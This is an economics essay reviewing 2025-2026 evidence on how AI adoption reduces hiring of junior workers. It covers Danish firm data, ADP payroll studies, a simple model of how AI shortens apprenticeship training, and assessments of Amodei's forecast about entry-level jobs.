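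Bidding for higher-paying contracts doesn't guarantee higher earnings. A translator who bids on 40 jobs worth $200 each and wins one in ten earns $800. If the same translator bids on 40 marketing jobs worth $600 each, with no record in that field, and wins one in 40, they earn $600. Someone who looked only at the bids would think the translator had moved into better-paid work, even though their earnings fell by $200.

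Newcomers may find this hardest. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that demand for novices fell in online labour markets even for work that AI complements. An experienced translator can offer to manage a whole product launch in German, but a beginner has no earlier launches to point to.

### Employers adjust hiring before pay

Employees differ from freelancers because an employer can respond to AI without changing anybody's contract. If 15 people leave a firm of 100 each year and the firm usually replaces them all, it can shrink by 5 per cent in a year by hiring only ten, without dismissing anyone or cutting their pay.

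Small firms in Denmark seem to have hired less after adopting AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' technology with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and measured how far each later departed from its earlier growth trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms was about 11 per cent below trend relative to firms that reported no AI use. The gap was 25 per cent in occupations exposed to AI and 7 per cent in others. It came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and wages didn't respond.

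The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger adopters moved people from exposed occupations to other occupations, and their total employment stayed on trend. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them. Bonin and colleagues don't claim AI caused the shortfall, since a firm's strategy may determine both its use of AI and its hiring. They found little effect on employment across the economy.

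An earlier Danish study, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, found effects smaller than 1 per cent. The newer results cover a longer period, during which the gap widened steadily, so an early study could easily have missed most of the gap.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The researchers inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using it. A company might both adopt AI and hire more people because business is good, so they compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. An affiliate in Brazil, for example, may start using AI because its parent company has, regardless of business conditions in Brazil.

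Junior workers' share of employment fell in the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment rose by 6.7 per cent over five years, junior employment fell by 3 per cent, and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. In a company that starts with 300 juniors and 700 seniors, those changes would mean nine fewer juniors and 47 more seniors, and the junior share would fall from 30 to 28 per cent. Some of the extra seniors could be juniors whom the company promoted and didn't replace.

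The Danish adopters fell behind their trend, while the companies with foreign affiliates may have grown modestly. Size could explain the difference, since such companies tend to be large, and large Danish adopters didn't shrink either.

The OpenAI and Upwork study cites Chandar and Klein Teeselink, and a Cleveland Fed working paper by Rinz (2026), *The recent evolution of AI-related labor demand*, as evidence that firms can adjust to AI largely through employment and hiring, while wages change less or in more varied ways. In Denmark, pay held steady at firms that had far fewer people in exposed occupations than their past growth would have predicted. Employers can therefore want less of the work even when pay holds steady for the people who still have jobs, which matters for the argument from pay to value.

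US unemployment data show a similar pattern. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Unemployed workers from these occupations were taking longer to find a job, but those with jobs were not losing or leaving them any faster.

Firms' savings from AI can also mislead about overall demand for labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms are substituting AI for labour at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the cost, so work that used to cost $100,000 would cost $4,000 to $5,000. According to the paper, these results don't imply that AI will replace labour overall, because demand for other workers, such as people who deploy and maintain AI systems, could grow faster.

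### How routine work pays for training

When a firm hires a junior, it gets some routine work now and perhaps an expert later, but clients don't pay separately for the training. A law firm might pay a trainee $80,000 a year and give up $20,000 worth of a senior lawyer's time to teach them. If the trainee prepares documents that the firm would otherwise have to buy for $70,000, training costs the firm $30,000 a year.

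If AI can prepare the same documents for $2,000, the trainee's work saves the firm only $2,000 and the cost of training rises to $98,000 a year. The teaching takes as much time as before, but the routine work no longer covers its cost. The firm also may not recover that money, because a rival can hire the lawyer once the training is over, so each firm would prefer the others to do the training.

In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink calls the loss of future experts a problem for society as well as for young people, and sees no clear solution yet. Radiology still fills almost all of its training places, but a law firm can stop hiring trainees at any time.

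Garicano and Rayo's model explains how such training can be profitable. The apprentice can't afford to pay for lessons, so they pay by accepting a wage below the value of their work. Because they can leave at any time and take what they have learned, the master teaches gradually, holding back enough to make staying worthwhile.

A simplified version shows where their threshold of $e$ comes from. Say that a fully trained worker produces $b$ a year, that both sides discount the future at a rate $r$, and that training lasts $T$ years, during which the master keeps everything the apprentice produces. After $t$ years, an apprentice who could earn $x_t$ a year elsewhere is just willing to stay if

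$$x_t = b\,e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The present value of the master's profit is $T\,b\,e^{-rT}$. Longer training gives the master more years of cheap work, but the apprentice has to know less in each of them. The profit is highest when training lasts $1/r$ years, and the apprentice then starts out producing $b/e$, about 37 per cent of an expert's output.

AI shortens training when it lets an untrained person produce more than that, because the apprentice starts at a higher level and has less left to learn. If AI alone produces $a$ a year, training lasts only $\ln(b/a)/r$ years, where $b$ is what an expert using AI produces a year and $r$ is the annual rate at which both sides discount the future. The table assumes that $b$ is \$100,000 and $r$ is 20 per cent.

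| What AI produces alone | Expert's output compared with AI's | Length of training | Master's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 3.3 times | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | 2 times | 3.5 years | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | 1.25 times | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| $95,000 | 1.05 times | 3 months | $24,000 |

Better AI need not harm training if it also makes experts more productive. If AI alone produces $50,000 and an expert using it produces $200,000, the ratio is 4 and training lasts the full five years. Training is at risk when AI catches up with experts without helping them much.

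The table probably overstates how much the master gains from having an apprentice, because it counts everything the apprentice produces. A master who could run the AI without an apprentice would gain only what the apprentice adds to the AI's work. In the first row, the most the master could make would then fall from $184,000 to about $98,000. A firm could therefore lose much of its interest in trainees well before AI gets close to replacing its experts.

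Firms could respond by paying trainees less, getting them to promise to stay, or charging clients more. Charging clients more would put a price on training for the first time, but a client who needs one contract this year gains little from the firm having good lawyers in ten years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that junior jobs are already disappearing comes from ADP, the payroll company whose data Richardson and Wang used to study IT workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses individual workers' monthly payroll records to compare employment over time by age and by occupations' exposure to AI. It controls for shocks to each firm. If a bank cut all its staff by a tenth, the cut wouldn't count as an effect of exposure, but it would if the bank cut a larger share of its young programmers than of its young staff in less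 exposed jobs.

A Stanford study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The study's first version, from August 2025, put the fall at 13 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds*.

The latest version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports a gap of 19 per cent as of June 2026. It uses a different measure, so the figures of 13, 16 and 19 per cent don't form a series. On the new measure, the gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in about a year.

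The 19 per cent gap is larger than the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

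As in Denmark, the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay has changed little so far (the data exclude bonuses and shares). The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, particularly among experienced workers.

The new version also distinguishes knowledge that takes practice from knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend heavily on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. This fits the idea that AI lowers the market value of a new graduate's knowledge before it lowers the value of an experienced colleague's. If so, graduates may be losing the jobs in which they would have acquired practical knowledge.

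### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* discusses work by Iscenko and Millet and by Frank and colleagues, which found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and that the timing better fits rising interest rates.

Higher interest rates could also hurt juniors more than their colleagues, because training is an investment. If training someone costs $30,000 now and brings the firm $40,000 in four years, that $40,000 is worth about $37,000 today at an interest rate of 2 per cent but only about $29,400 at 8 per cent. The firm would hire the trainee at the lower rate but not at the higher one, whether or not AI existed.

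Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It has also kept growing since interest rates peaked. They add that interest rates don't easily explain why losses are concentrated both among the young and in occupations where people use AI to automate. Training costs might explain why the losses are concentrated among the young, but it is much harder to see why they would make the losses depend on how people use AI.

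Torsten Slok of Apollo blames young people's difficulties on a "low-hire, low-fire" job market (Fortune, 2026). When firms hire and dismiss few people, those with jobs are safe and newcomers suffer. This could explain much of the general difficulty of finding a first job, but it doesn't by itself explain why employment of young workers grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of the differences began before AI was widely used. They also note that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe the patterns as suggestive and say they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused.

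Other American evidence from 2026 is mixed. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, examined online job adverts for the New York Fed and found little sign that AI had caused a distinct fall in demand for workers. At the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found some link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers, and inferred that AI had affected total unemployment only slightly. In September, Smith (2026) concluded more confidently in the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for jobs in which it can do the tasks more efficiently than people.

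Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new group of graduates was looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the recent graduates' rate, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

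This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but it doesn't contradict the payroll data. If ten out of 100 graduates can't get the programming jobs they trained for, and eight of them find work in shops or hospitals, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, although a much larger share of the programming jobs may have gone. Those eight graduates earn a wage, but they aren't getting the training that would have made them senior programmers.

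### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He later told Fox News that up to half could disappear within one to five years, including jobs in finance, consulting, law and technology.

Garicano replies that automating tasks is not the same as eliminating jobs, because firms will still need people for strong bundles and for settling conflicts. He doesn't expect mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition, but he accepts that workers' share of total income may fall.

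His answer is more convincing for managers than for their trainees. Junior jobs often consist of the clear, routine tasks that are easiest to separate, and juniors rarely have the authority to settle a dispute between departments. A firm could keep all its strong bundles and still stop hiring the people who used to help with them, as Gans's result about junior workers suggests. Garicano himself says the disruption of junior career ladders is real.

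The payroll data show a much slower decline than Amodei predicted. Losing half of all jobs in five years would require a fall of about 13 per cent a year. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since November 2022, and at that rate it would fall by about 15 per cent in five years. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

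The forecast still has until 2030, and the decline may not stay at 3 per cent a year, because firms are adopting AI quickly. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. Employers can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay, and they have little reason to announce it. The number of people hired into their first job would therefore be a better early test of the forecast than layoffs or wages.
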